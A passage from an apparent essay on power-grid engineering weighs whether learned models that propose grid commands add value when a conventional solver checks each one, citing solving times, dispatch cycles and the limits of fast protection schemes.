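The grid tasks most similar to Google's are slow and reversible, such as adjusting voltage settings within a narrow range. Google's experience provides very little evidence about whether a learned model should trip generators after a fault.

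### Does a fully checked model add anything?

The same objection applies to all these designs. If a conventional calculation can tell whether a command is safe, it could often find a good command too, so the learned model adds cost and maintenance for little benefit. The results of Kemabonta and colleagues support this. Their best speed-up cut the typical solving time in South Carolina from 0.58 to 0.36 seconds, which hardly matters in a five-minute dispatch cycle. Every prediction still needed the solver, and a simple linear starting point worked about as well. At Jim Bridger, linear regression beat the neural network.

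Checking an answer can be far easier than finding one. At a hundredth of a second each, checking all the million or so settings of 20 substation switches would take nearly three hours, while checking 50 suggestions from a learned model would take half a second. Conventional search methods can also avoid trying every combination, so the learned model has to beat them as well as brute force. Solvers also slow down when the grid is under stress. On the Texas test grid, Bhan and colleagues found that an increase in demand of less than 10 per cent raised the solving time from 24 to 83 seconds. A good starting point from a learned model is more useful then, if the model has learned from similar conditions.

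Checking also makes the model easier to validate. If a solver reliably rejects unsafe answers, the model's mistakes mostly cause delays, and a company can learn how common they are from everyday operation instead of waiting decades for a record of rare faults. Dispatch runs 288 times a day, so a learned starting point that delays 1 per cent of runs would cause about three delays a day. These would do little harm if the company also ran the solver from its normal starting point on a second computer and used whichever run finished first.

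This reply works only where there is time to run the check and the check covers the real danger. The Jim Bridger scheme has 20 milliseconds to act, so any checking of learned settings has to happen before the fault. In Spain, a check that tested only whether transmission voltages were within limits could have approved commands while plants were already disconnecting.
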